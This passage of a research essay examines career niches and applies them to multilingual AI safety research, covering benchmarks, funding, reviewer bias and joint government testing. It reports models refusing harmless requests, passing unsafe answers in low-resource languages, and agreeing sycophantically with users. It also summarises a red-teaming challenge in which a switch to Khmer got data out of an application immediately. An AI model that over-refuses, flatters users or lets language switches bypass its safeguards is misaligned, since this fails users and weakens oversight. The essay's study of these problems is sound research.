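The sociologist Sharon Collins (not the Collins who wrote about outsiders within) studied managers whose companies had hired them partly because of their race. Her book *Black Corporate Executives* draws on two sets of interviews with the most successful Black executives in Chicago's major corporations. Few large companies had hired Black managers before the 1960s. They began hiring them because they needed staff and because of new federal rules against discrimination, boycotts by Black customers and urban unrest.

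The companies moved many of these managers into what Collins calls "racialized" jobs, such as running affirmative action programmes, dealing with community groups or selling to Black customers. White employees still dominated ordinary management, sales and accounting, according to a press release on Newswise. People in the new posts rose quickly because companies under political pressure wanted Black managers in visible positions, but they rarely reached the top. Collins (1997) observed in *Black Mobility in White Corporations* that after more than 30 years of pressure on companies to diversify, there were more Black managers but hardly any more Black men in powerful decision-making jobs.

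Economists tend to explain careers by human capital, the skills and knowledge people have built up, while many sociologists point to the kinds of jobs open to people. Collins argued that the two interact, because a company's division of work determines which skills its managers can acquire. A manager who runs an affirmative action programme for ten years learns employment law and how to negotiate with activists. A colleague in sales or manufacturing learns to run a unit that has to make a profit. When the company needs a new divisional head, it can truthfully cite lack of experience as its reason for rejecting the first manager.

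In Collins's account, the job itself leaves people less able to do other work, whereas in typecasting, employers underestimate what someone can do. A fairer assessment of the manager's abilities later on would therefore not be enough. The company would have had to give the manager different work years earlier.

Some executives used racialized jobs to move into mainstream ones. For others, the pay and status were "golden handcuffs" that made it hard to leave for an ordinary job. These jobs also became insecure in the 1980s, when fear of unrest had faded and companies were cutting managers. The cancelled grants for health disparities research were vulnerable in the same way, because both the jobs and the grants depended on political demand that could disappear.

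Collins's study is the closest available test of whether people can enter a field through a niche but then struggle to move out of it. It follows people from identity-based hiring into their later careers, which the dissertation data and the tenure votes could not do. Her interviewees all came from one group, and some held mainstream jobs while others held racialized ones. Detecting a topic penalty requires this kind of comparison, although the "topic" here is a type of job.

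The study is still limited to successful people in one city describing their own careers. Managers who gave up early are missing, so the interviews can't show how often racialized jobs stalled careers. Executives in those jobs may also have differed from those in mainstream jobs from the start. Some may have wanted to work for Black communities, and companies might have put their most promising recruits in sales. The interviews are better evidence of how careers stalled than of how many executives would have gone further in other jobs.

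The mechanism applies best to researchers whose niche gives them different work from everyone else's. A scientist who spends ten years recruiting volunteers for trials designed by foreign partners gets little experience designing studies, much as a manager who spends ten years on affirmative action work gets little experience running a factory. Extra mentoring and committee work can have the same effect on a professor in the United States.

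Collins's account of executives applies less well to researchers who do the same kind of work as those outside their niche. An economist who estimates the effect of school fees in Ghana uses the same statistics as one who studies them in Ohio. If the first economist can't get hired to study Ohio, a lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason, and typecasting or channelling is more plausible. Researchers also have an advantage over the executives because outsiders can read their work.

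### When specialists do better

Even without prejudice or typecasting, a researcher may do better by staying on one topic. Earlier researchers disagreed about this. Generalists can carry ideas from one field to another, while specialists know their own field well enough to see what is missing. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, argued that whether specializing is better depends on how fast a field is changing.

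They start from the idea that new work mostly combines existing ideas. In a slow field, specialists gradually use up the promising combinations, and a generalist can bring in ideas from elsewhere without falling behind. In a fast field, new ideas keep arriving from within. Specialists understand these sooner, and someone following three fields at once struggles to keep up.

It is hard to test how a field's pace affects specialists and generalists, because good researchers also make their fields move faster. Teodoridis and colleagues therefore used the collapse of the Soviet Union. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely cut off from the West, and when contact opened up, their results changed some areas of theoretical mathematics much more than others, a change that mathematicians elsewhere had not caused. Generalists had done best where the pace was slow, and specialists gained on them where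 it increased. Specialists also became more sought after as co-authors in the faster areas, and generalists in the slower ones.

Long practice on one topic could also make a researcher slower to see how things work on another, which may partly explain the pivot penalty. Teodoridis and colleagues cite a 1942 experiment in which the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles that all had the same laborious solution, followed by others that also had a much simpler one. Nobody who had worked through the full set noticed the simpler solution, but over 60% of a group told to be careful did.

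Other evidence favours specialists more generally. According to the ETH Board's *The days of the generalist are gone. Long live the specialist!*, a team at the Swiss university EPFL found that specialisation gave more than 30,000 biomedical researchers a significant and lasting advantage in career impact. This fits the mathematicians' results if biomedicine has been moving quickly, as areas such as genomics have. But some specialists may have stayed with their first topic because they were already succeeding in it.

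Nagle and Teodoridis (2020), in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, studied how researchers took up the Microsoft Kinect. It was launched as a motion sensor for a games console, but scientists unexpectedly began using it in research. Nagle and Teodoridis compared researchers of similar ability whose earlier work differed in breadth, and argued that breadth helps people recognise and use knowledge from outside their field.

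This is consistent with the result for mathematicians because the new knowledge came from different places. The Soviet results arrived within the mathematicians' own specialties, where depth helped them use the new work, while the Kinect came from outside most researchers' fields, where breadth helped. Researchers who want to leave a niche are likewise moving into a topic outside their specialty, and if that topic is moving fast, they will also be competing with specialists who already know it in depth. Depth in the old topic doesn't help much unless some of it applies to the new one.

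### What makes a move easier

Skills that serve both topics probably help most. Zuckerman and colleagues expected employers to pay little attention to categories when two categories require the same skills, since employers would have no reason to screen people out. They also mention a restaurant owner who will consider a pastry chef for head chef because the trade sees one job as a step towards the other. An epidemiologist who has run trials of malaria drugs can use the same designs to test vaccines, and will cite many of the same journals, so the pivot measure would also register only a short move. For researchers who test AI models in their own language, how easily they can move depends largely on how closely their methods match those used in general safety work.

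People in the new field can vouch for someone who lacks a record there. In the doctoral admissions data, the penalty for changing discipline was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the target discipline. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* calls this evidence suggestive. Applicants with such a letter have probably already worked with the referee and learned something about the field, so a letter from the same professor might help a student without that experience much less.

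Co-authors would help in the same way if they work on the new topic. In Fry and Ganguli's study, the colleagues of returned trainees gained co-authors abroad but did not publish more on other subjects, which suggests that most of the new co-authors were in the same niche. One casting director advised typecast actors to turn down their usual parts and perhaps take a small role in a big film. For a researcher, the equivalent might be a middle place in the author list of a paper on another topic. This would be useful for changing field, though it would do little to prove independence.

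It is harder to say when to move, because the evidence is mixed. The film data suggest that it helps to be known for one kind of work until one is established, and to broaden soon afterwards. A researcher who waits for tenure before changing topic follows similar reasoning. But the executives in Collins's study became less qualified for mainstream jobs the longer they did other work, and the pivot penalty applies to senior scientists as well. Researchers who wait until employers believe they can do more than one thing may by then have lost the ability to do so.

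Researchers can reduce this risk by developing a second line of work while the niche still provides their income. Suppose the researcher with 80% of their references in language technology moves to 60%, then 40%, then 20%, over several years. The distances between successive stages are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.06, or about 0.2 in total, compared with 0.53 for a single jump. The formula gives small steps disproportionately small distances, and Hill and colleagues' data don't show that a series of them would lead to a smaller total penalty. Still, each paper along the way would reach some readers who already knew the researcher's work, and the researcher would learn the new topic while still getting credit for the old one.

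Researchers need time they control to move gradually to a new topic. A tenured professor can usually find a day a week for a side project, but most of the HIV laboratory's staff had one-year contracts and could not.

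## Who does multilingual AI safety research, and what have they done next?

Multilingual safety researchers build test sets, judge models' answers, train models to refuse or help appropriately in several languages, and study how models represent those languages internally. Skills that general alignment researchers also use make it easier to move between the two fields, so the table separates them from skills that depend on knowing a language.

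| Task | Skills that general alignment work also uses | Skills specific to a language |
|---|---|---|
| Building test sets | Defining kinds of harm, choosing a balanced sample | Writing natural prompts, knowing local dangers and taboos, restoring meaning lost in translation |
| Judging answers | Writing grading rules, checking how far graders agree | Telling a real refusal from a garbled one, recognising insults and tone |
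| Training models | Training on pairs of better and worse answers, checking for needless refusals | Correcting translated training data |
| Studying representations | Finding and changing the parts of a model that affect refusals | Very little, beyond checking that the output still makes sense |

### Building tests and judging answers

Some ways of building a test don't require anyone who speaks the language. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found that many teams ran an existing English test through machine translation. Others had people check a small part of the translation, translated everything by hand or wrote new prompts themselves. Some collected posts from social media, and others had a language model generate prompts, which they filtered or adapted to local conditions.

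Translated tests can miss dangers that exist only locally. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that one of OpenAI's open models recommended toxic local products to Hausa users as safe. A test translated from English probably wouldn't mention those products, and a grader unfamiliar with them might not notice the mistake.

For other tasks, a good translation system can replace much of a speaker's work. The same review describes a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues, which found that translating text into English before checking it for toxicity worked better than using a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages (those with little digital text to train on). But naively translated training data made LionGuard 2, a content filter for Singapore, perform worse. Singlish, the local variety of English, borrows from several other languages,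 which may make it especially hard to translate.

Early tests found that safety training was weaker in some languages than in English. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) used their XSafety test on four widely used models. ChatGPT did worst on requests that were not openly violent but that took common sense to recognize as dangerous. The researchers concluded that safety training in English carried over only partly to other languages.

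*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages, together spoken by more than 1.2 billion people. Some models refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts, while others let unsafe answers through. The paper reported that safety judgments agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If that means the same verdict in all 12 languages, the figure sounds worse than it is, because a model with an 84% chance of a "safe" verdict in each language, independently of the others, would get the same verdict in all 12 only about 12% of the time. Unreliable grading in some languages would also lower agreement, even if the model behaved the same in all of them.

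The safety gap between English and other languages has closed for some of the best models, at least in languages that developers have covered well. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares the safety scores of 14 models on 670 English prompts with their scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets. The other 12 models scored 0.03 lower on average on the four-language set than on the English one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell furthest, from 0.65 to 0.53. These figures understate the gap because the larger set includes English. If each language has the same number of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. GPT-5.4-mini graded the responses, so the scores also depend on how well it understands those languages.

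### Training models and looking inside them

Translating safety data does not always make a model safer. *The Language Barrier* (2024) compares two ways of training a model on translations of a well-known English dataset of human preferences between answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns from people's comparisons of answers. Both methods made the model less harmful when the training language was high-resource, but they brought little or no improvement in low-resource languages. If a model has seen too little text in a language to follow instructions in it, it needs more ordinary training text, and providing that is not specifically a safety task.

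Other teams try to extend the safety of a model's strongest language to its other languages. *MPO* (2025) uses the "reward gap", a measure of how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. The gap was smaller in lower-resource languages, where the models were also less safe. The method trains a model to bring the gap in its other languages closer to the gap in its strongest. The team tested six languages and used Google Translate to produce the prompts for its initial measurements. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests models in ten languages after training them in only English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. A researcher could run most of these experiments without knowing Swahili or Javanese, two of the languages left out of training.

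Such experiments also teach lessons that apply in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who trained open multilingual models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. Some of the models became less safe because the training data included o1-mini's ambiguous answers to borderline requests. Removing those answers reduced the problem. Anyone who trains one model on another's answers has to check for similar ambiguity.

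Work on a model's internal representations is closest to general alignment research. Liang and colleagues (2026), also covered by that review, found that a small share of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) is responsible for most of its safety behaviour. They identified those weights using a language in which the model was safe, then calculated a change to the weights that would make the model process harmful requests in low-resource languages more as it did in the safe language. This needed no further training and hardly affected the model's general reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues (2025) instead looked for components that contribute to harmful answers in a particular language and adjusted only those. Researchers who do this work learn methods they could also use to study deception or other behaviour in English.

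However, most people who enter through their language probably don't start there. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) notes that only a few articles deal with multilingual training data and training experiments. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 people who work on low-resource languages, in language technology generally, and found that 47% had created data and 33% had annotated it, but only 9% had built models. An annotator learns less that transfers to general alignment than someone who trains models, even if they coauthor a paper.

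Building tests can still lead towards alignment work when the question is broad enough. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, across several languages. It argues that existing multilingual tests mostly check whether a model refuses, so they miss cases where it goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. Someone who has designed a sycophancy test in Hindi has already worked on a central problem in general alignment and can reuse most of the design in English.

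### How many papers, and in which languages?

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 safety papers from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main international body for language technology research. They found a large and growing gap between English and other languages. Even non-English languages with plenty of data received very little attention, and researchers rarely studied any of them on its own. Papers on English also documented their language poorly, much as the sociologists in Igarashi's sample rarely explained why they had chosen the United States.

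Two newer reviews cover other parts of the field.

| Review | Papers | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | Nearly 300 | Safety papers in any language from ACL events, 2020–2024 | Papers published elsewhere |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | 43 | Studies of safety beyond English, June 2021 to June 2025 | Papers on a single language |
| *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* | 50 | Studies of safety in low-resource and multilingual settings, after 2020 | Papers only on English and papers without experiments |

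The totals depend on what each team counted, so they don't show whether the field grew or shrank. The review of 43 studies gives better evidence of growth, because its quarterly counts rose noticeably from late 2023. Yong and colleagues selected papers whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", which would miss a paper on Arabic hate speech whose abstract contained neither word. Krasnodębska and colleagues left out single-language papers because their methods and findings resembled those of the others. That is reasonable in a review of methods, but it excludes many of the papers that matter most for careers, such as a Hausa speaker's first paper on Hausa.

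The 43 studies covered 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appeared in 22 data sets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appeared in one each. Almost 90% of the data sets included at least one language from the best-resourced group, and fewer than 8% included one from the group with almost no digital text. A French speaker would therefore face far more competition in this niche than a Nyanja speaker, but would also find more data and colleagues.

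### Who writes the papers?

Multilingual safety researchers work in universities, public institutes and companies. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* has 12 authors, seven of whom have a post at an African institution, including four at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon. Krasnodębska and all her co-authors work at NASK, a Polish research institute. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri work at Oracle, an American software company. These affiliations don't show which languages the researchers grew up with. None of the three reviews includes a count of people working in the field.

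Older evidence from language technology suggests that small groups form around particular languages. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, scored how closely authors were tied to each language, from 0 to 1. Scores tended to be higher for languages with fewer resources, and the researchers suggested that some groups might work only on those languages. But Japanese, Mandarin, Turkish and Hindi all scored above 0.75, while Igbo scored 0.13 and Burmese 0.02, so neither of those two had much of a dedicated research community despite having millions of speakers.

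*Building Better* surveyed people on why they did this work. Among those who wanted to build language technology, 60% were more interested in their own languages and 38% in covering as many languages as possible. Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad linked the interest in one's own language to a feeling of duty towards it, like the duty that some sociologists of colour felt to study race. Many respondents worked on high-resource languages at the same time, so work on a small language doesn't necessarily confine people to it.

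### Following the early authors

Two searches of arXiv, where many computer scientists post their papers, found no study of what multilingual safety researchers did later in their careers. A small trace can show how such a study would work. It starts with researchers who published multilingual safety papers in 2023 and 2024, looks up their later work in public professional records, and sorts it into multilingual work, general alignment work or neither. A paper counts as general alignment if its title concerns the safety or aims of models and doesn't mention languages.

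So far, we have traced what researchers did next for one paper, a 2023 study in which Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4's safety training was weaker in low-resource languages.

| Later work of the paper's three authors | Authors |
|---|---|
| Published on multilingual safety again | 2 |
| Of those two, also published on general alignment | At least 1 |
| Later work not traced | 1 |

The two who stayed both worked on the 2025 survey, according to *Zheng-Xin Yong*, an author page in the ACL's online archive. *Zheng Xin Yong*, a page in a database of computer science papers, lists at least six papers from 2025. By title, two concern general alignment, two concern multilingual questions and two concern neither. The database carries a warning that it may mix people with similar names, but Yong's own professional page also describes current research on both safety alignment and multilinguality.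 Yong's case shows that one person could add general alignment work without giving up multilingual work, but one case can't show how often people do so.

*All Languages Matter* has seven authors, whom the trace doesn't yet cover. The study reappeared as a chapter of *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), which also covers whether models' answers are correct and fair, so the multilingual study fitted easily into general work on testing.

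Other data on computer scientists suggest what a larger trace might find. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, identified 5,403 researchers who had published at least three natural language processing (NLP) papers between 2015 and 2020 and worked mostly in that field. Of these, 4,181 (77%) published at least one more NLP paper in 2021–2026. The other 23% may have left research, changed subject, or published outside the 23 conferences and journals he covered. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that authors in five AI subfields mostly kept to stable topics from one period to the next. So it wouldn't be surprising if most of the early multilingual safety authors had stayed in the niche, and this alone wouldn't show that it had trapped them.

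Jurgens's results also show why a change of conference is a poor sign that a researcher has changed topics. On average, the established researchers published about 4% of their papers at general machine learning conferences in 2015 and 31% in 2025, while the share at language technology conferences fell from nearly 80% to 63%. He attributed this more to changing habits about where to publish than to new topics. He also estimated that an NLP paper receives 75–118% more citations at a general machine learning conference than it would at a language technology conference. A researcher who presents a Swahili safety test at a general machine learning conference may gain readers in alignment without changing subject.

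A larger trace could use his method of sorting papers. He had a language model decide from each title and abstract, without seeing the venue, whether the paper was about NLP. Compared with 402 labels made by hand, the model did well overall, but about a fifth of the papers it labelled as NLP from general machine learning conferences were not about NLP. Multilingual safety is probably harder to separate from alignment, because many papers belong to both. Counting each such paper as both would be better than forcing a choice, though the distance score that Hill and colleagues used for changes of topic needs no labels.

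### Why the trace favours people who kept publishing

Tracking authors through their later papers misses those who stop publishing. Suppose 100 people work on the early papers, 60 never publish again, and 20 of the other 40 add general alignment work. Counting only people with later papers would suggest that half broadened their work, when the true share is 20%. Some of the 60 may have joined company safety teams that publish little, so a lack of later papers doesn't necessarily mean a career failed.

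Starting from a well-known paper makes this bias worse. Yong's co-author Bach is also his doctoral supervisor, and first-time authors with an established co-author are more likely to stay in research. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) compares 158,870 first-time computer science authors who had an established co-author with 15,331 who wrote only with other newcomers. The first group did better on all three measures of staying in the field. Established researchers may help newcomers continue, or they may pick students who would have continued anyway. Either way, the careers of a team of first-time authors in Kano might go very differently after their paper.

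Tracing careers by name adds another bias, because people with rare names and professional home pages are easier to follow. Several researchers may share some of the names on *All Languages Matter*. Jurgens combined six databases and matched identity numbers, profile links and co-authors to tell people apart. Without similar checks, anyone tracing these careers could credit one researcher with another's alignment papers.

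*Beyond Good Intentions* (Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla, 2026) studied the ACL's archive and found that first-time authors on papers with at least 15 authors had almost no chance of publishing again. Projects that build data for many languages often have long author lists, and some present themselves as a way into research for junior people from poorer countries. But the finding covers papers with many authors on any subject, not just multilingual ones. The study also counts later papers only if they are in the ACL's archive, so it would treat someone who moved to a general machine learning conference as having stopped publishing.

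By their yearly counts, 217 of the 431 papers with more than 15 authors published since 2015 appeared in 2024 or 2025, so many of the first-time authors had only a year or two to publish again. Their chance of doing so would probably rise with more time, but it would have to rise a lot before these projects looked like a reliable start to a research career.

### Annotators and testers who never became authors

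Many people who supply the language skills are never listed as authors. *Building Better* describes why this happens more often with small languages. Few speakers of these languages are on the usual websites for hiring annotators, so researchers turn to personal contacts and online volunteer communities, which often have no clear rules on pay or credit.

More than 67% of survey respondents said they had gone without proper credit, such as pay or authorship, at least once. Of those who had spent between a day and more than a month on annotation, 40% reported negative experiences. Some junior researchers had heard that joining a community project was prestigious and would look good on a CV. Others received company merchandise for months of work, and some said that more prominent people had taken first authorship of papers after contributing little. The survey reached people through social media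 and professional networks, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. It also probably missed annotators who had already left the field, whose experiences may have been worse.

Even less is known about contract testers, whom companies pay to check how their models behave in other languages. The survey covered annotators in general, and tracing authors misses anyone who isn't named on a paper. *Beyond Good Intentions* mentions exploitative labour practices involving contractors in poorer countries, citing research on automated content moderation in low-resource languages. To find out what the testers did next, a researcher would need companies' payment records or interviews with the testers.

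Project leaders could make future traces more complete by offering authorship earlier. Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad recommend agreeing on the authorship rules before a project starts and telling annotators how they can become co-authors. Annotators could, for example, help design the experiments, analyse errors in their language or write part of the paper. Those tasks would also teach them more of the skills used in general alignment work.

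## Does multilingual AI safety share the conditions that held people back elsewhere?

The annotators who are paid by the hour but get no authorship are in much the same position as the staff of the East African HIV laboratory, who ran trials that foreign partners had designed. That division of labour is one of five conditions that narrowed careers in the older niches. The others were separate or smaller budgets, reviewers who saw the work as specific to one group or region, demand that came in surges, and few ways to move into other work.

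### Separate budgets

Funders of alignment research and funders of language technology ran separate calls for proposals in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy, asked for work on the risks of the most capable AI systems. The call's first aim was to explain why models still learn goals that fail in unfamiliar conditions, despite their safety training, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. The grants were open to people anywhere, and *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* gives their size. Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation also ran a joint call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, on systems in which many AI agents interact. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI laboratories, runs a fund described in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

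HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) reported that the Masakhane African Languages Hub had opened a funding call with Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org.

| Call | Subject | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | Misalignment and other risks from the most capable systems | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to more than $5 million |
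| Cooperative AI Foundation | Safety of systems with many agents | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million |
| AI Safety Fund | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of agents, synthetic content | More than $5 million among 11 grantees |
| LINGUA Africa | AI for African languages | $50,000 to $250,000, plus up to $400,000 in cloud computing credits |

A safety project in Hausa could fit the Schmidt call, because a language that a model rarely saw in training is an unfamiliar condition in which it might fail. But the applicant would have to persuade alignment reviewers of that. Language funders already accept that Hausa matters, but they mostly want data. An earlier Masakhane call asked for data sets in 50 African languages, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026), and Microsoft's *LINGUA Open Call* asks for them in European languages.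 One of the LINGUA Africa projects Microsoft has announced is a language resource for health.

Funders who care about safety have a good reason to pay for basic data first. The UN Development Programme's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* argues that nobody can yet systematically test models for safety in most low-resource languages, because the models must first understand the script and follow instructions. But a researcher on a data grant will spend two years on something other than safety.

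The largest cash grant from LINGUA Africa is a quarter of the maximum grant in Schmidt's smaller tier. The computing credits narrow the difference, but they can't be used to pay a doctoral student. The Gates Foundation and Google.org also backed both Masakhane calls, so a change of priorities at either could hurt many African projects at once.

Multilingual AI safety therefore has separate budgets, with smaller cash grants on the language side. At NIH, applications on the topics that Black scientists favoured did worse mainly because they went to institutes with low award rates. Without award rates for these calls, we can't tell whether the separate budgets lower anyone's chances. The student in Kano may well have a better chance with Masakhane than with Schmidt Sciences.

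### Reviewers who see a language, not a result

Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, measured how often reviewers in language technology judge a paper by the language it studies. For example, one reviewer asked for Japanese tests in a paper that studied only Korean. That request would be fair if the paper had claimed its method worked in any language. Reviewers can also be biased in a paper's favour, by praising the choice of a neglected language and ignoring the methods.

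At least three language technology researchers labelled each of 529 passages from reviews. The team used the labels to test six language models and chose the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to search 15,645 reviews from six conferences and review cycles.

| Languages studied | Reviews | With unfair criticism | With unearned praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 0.35% | 0.02% |
| One other language | 676 | 10.5% | 4.6% |
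| Several named languages | 1,913 | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| "Multilingual", languages not all named | 595 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Barkhordar and colleagues reported that bias was about 40 times as common in reviews of papers on one language other than English as in reviews of papers on English. That figure includes both criticism and praise, and the ratio for criticism alone is about 30. Part of the gap also comes from the definition of bias, which counts requests to add English, and papers on English can't receive those. The fairest comparison uses a complaint that both kinds of paper can receive, that the researchers should have tested more languages. Based on the study's breakdown, this complaint appeared in about 45 of the 676 reviews of papers on another language (6.7%) and about 40 of the 12,125 reviews of papers on English (0.3%), so it was still about 20 times as common for papers on another language.

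If a paper on Hausa has three reviewers and each has a 10.5% chance of making an unfair criticism, the chance that at least one does so is about 28%. The true figure for Hausa could be quite different, because Chinese was the only language other than English with enough reviews for a reliable estimate of its own. The rate of biased reviews for Chinese was also 10.5%, but that includes biased praise as well as criticism.

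Reviewers have little scientific reason to ask for more languages mainly when a paper isn't about English. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) cites Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025), who found that English-based methods for making models less toxic carried over only partly to other languages and often made the models' text worse. Reviewers who worry about whether results generalise should therefore ask this of English papers too.

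Reviewers rarely think to ask, partly because researchers tend to name a language only when it isn't English. When an abstract mentioned no language but used a well-known English test, Barkhordar and colleagues had to count the paper as English. Most of their software's errors in identifying languages came from papers that left English unstated or were unclear about which languages they covered. In safety research, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* cites a survey in which 113 of 144 data sets were only in English. A safety test for Taiwanese Mandarin, by contrast, has Taiwan in its title.

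In the last row of the table, papers that claimed to be multilingual without naming all their languages attracted almost no bias, perhaps because reviewers had no particular language to object to. This suggests that authors could avoid bias by leaving languages unnamed, which would be a poor solution. The software may also have missed some bias against these papers, since it was given only the title, the abstract and the review.

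Papers on data sets and tests drew unfair criticism in 2.2% of reviews, compared with 0.7% for papers on modelling. That matters for multilingual safety because much of the work is building tests. But these rates cover papers on all languages, and papers on data may be more likely to concern a language other than English. Barkhordar and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effect of the type of paper from the effect of the language studied.

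They also didn't show how the comments affected scores or acceptance. Public reviews come mostly from accepted papers, so the sample probably misses some papers that were rejected partly because of an unfair reviewer. Some objections to this literature are fair. *Beyond Good Intentions*, by Ousidhoum and colleagues, examined 100 papers on multilingual and low-resource language technology. Of these, 55% gave serving a community as a goal, 48% gave reducing inequality, and 42% relied on weak support such as anecdotes, the researchers' own earlier papers or unproven threats. A reviewer can reasonably doubt that a test set will reduce inequality, although that is a different complaint from asking for Japanese.

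This condition is present in language technology, and it looks like a topic penalty, because the study counted comments about the language studied, regardless of who wrote the paper. For the general machine learning conferences that also publish alignment work, the evidence concerns authors rather than topics. Barkhordar and colleagues cite Lepp and Smith (2025), who found that reviewers at ICLR, one of these conferences, harshly judged the writing style of authors from countries where English is less widely spoken. That could hurt the student in Kano even on a paper about English, though the effect might be smaller because Nigeria's universities teach in English.

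### Who designs and who labels

The best-documented project of this kind is a joint test by government AI safety institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested two open models in ten languages. They translated 699 English prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy into nine other languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili, for a total of over 6,000.

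Singapore's institute tried out the settings, ran the tests in all ten languages, wrote the guide for annotators and analysed the results. The other institutes mostly translated prompts, checked machine translations and judged the answers, though Japan and Australia also ran their own tests. The institutes discussed the definitions, and their objections led Singapore to add a "not applicable" category for answers that fitted neither label.

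As in the HIV laboratory, one partner designed the study and the others supplied material that only they could supply. However, the lead partner, Singapore, is a small Asian country, not a former colonial power or the main source of the others' salaries, and the other partners were government bodies with their own staff. The report names 46 contributors, so the people who did the language work at least got their names on it. But a Kenyan annotator who had only followed Singapore's guide would have learned less about designing a test than the people who wrote the guide.

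Some papers on small languages come from people in the communities concerned. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), writing for a group called Black in AI Safety & Ethics, checked whether data sets that claim to cover many languages do so properly for each one. In one case, the Hausa part fell below the translation standard set by the data set's own creators, while the Swahili part, produced by the same process, passed easily. They also found no material written by native speakers on self-harm or sexual content in the African languages they studied. Their project is an example of people from a niche judging other people's work instead of supplying data for it.

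Broader counts are harder to interpret. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that more first authors worked at institutions in China than in any other country, with the United States and India next. A researcher in Beijing or Delhi could be working on a local language or on someone else's. In *Building Better*, some of the people Ousidhoum and colleagues surveyed complained that data sets use the standard version of a language because well-funded institutions and established researchers hold the power. That suggests speakers don't always decide which variety of their language goes into data sets.

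The division of labour therefore exists for annotators and testers. Whether it extends to who leads the papers is unknown, because nobody seems to have compared the languages that first and last authors speak with the languages they study.

### Will governments keep asking?

The surge of Ebola money into West Africa had no lasting effect that Fry could detect on research about other diseases. Government interest in multilingual safety is so recent that it, too, could have no lasting effect. The clearest sign that it may last comes from Singapore, where the media regulator, IMDA, started a roughly yearly contest in late 2024 to make AI systems misbehave. In the first round, more than 350 people from nine countries looked for stereotypes in regional languages. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), the next round had just over 80 participants, but from 14 countries,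 who tried to make AI applications leak data.

The subject had changed completely, but the language element stayed. IMDA gave the example of a participant who needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract protected data from an application in English, but got it immediately in Khmer. One person's experience with one application is weak evidence about Khmer in general, but it helps explain why a government that cares about data leaks would keep inviting Khmer speakers.

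The institutes' wider network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has turned to other matters. Its first guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), mostly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of safeguards, such as the multilingual exercise. It does tell evaluators to check automatic grading against human judgments, which for a test in Telugu would require people who read Telugu. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

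At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, governments and companies also committed to working together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed the commitment in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, but pointed out that it is not binding and that more resources would have to follow.

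We don't yet know whether demand comes in surges, because two years are too few to distinguish a surge from steady growth, and much of the continuity so far comes from one small country. For now, a researcher with a permanent job at an institute is less vulnerable to a fall in demand than one on a project grant. When the institutes took up agents, at least 19 of the 46 contributors to the multilingual exercise also worked on the network's joint test of them.

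### Routes to other work

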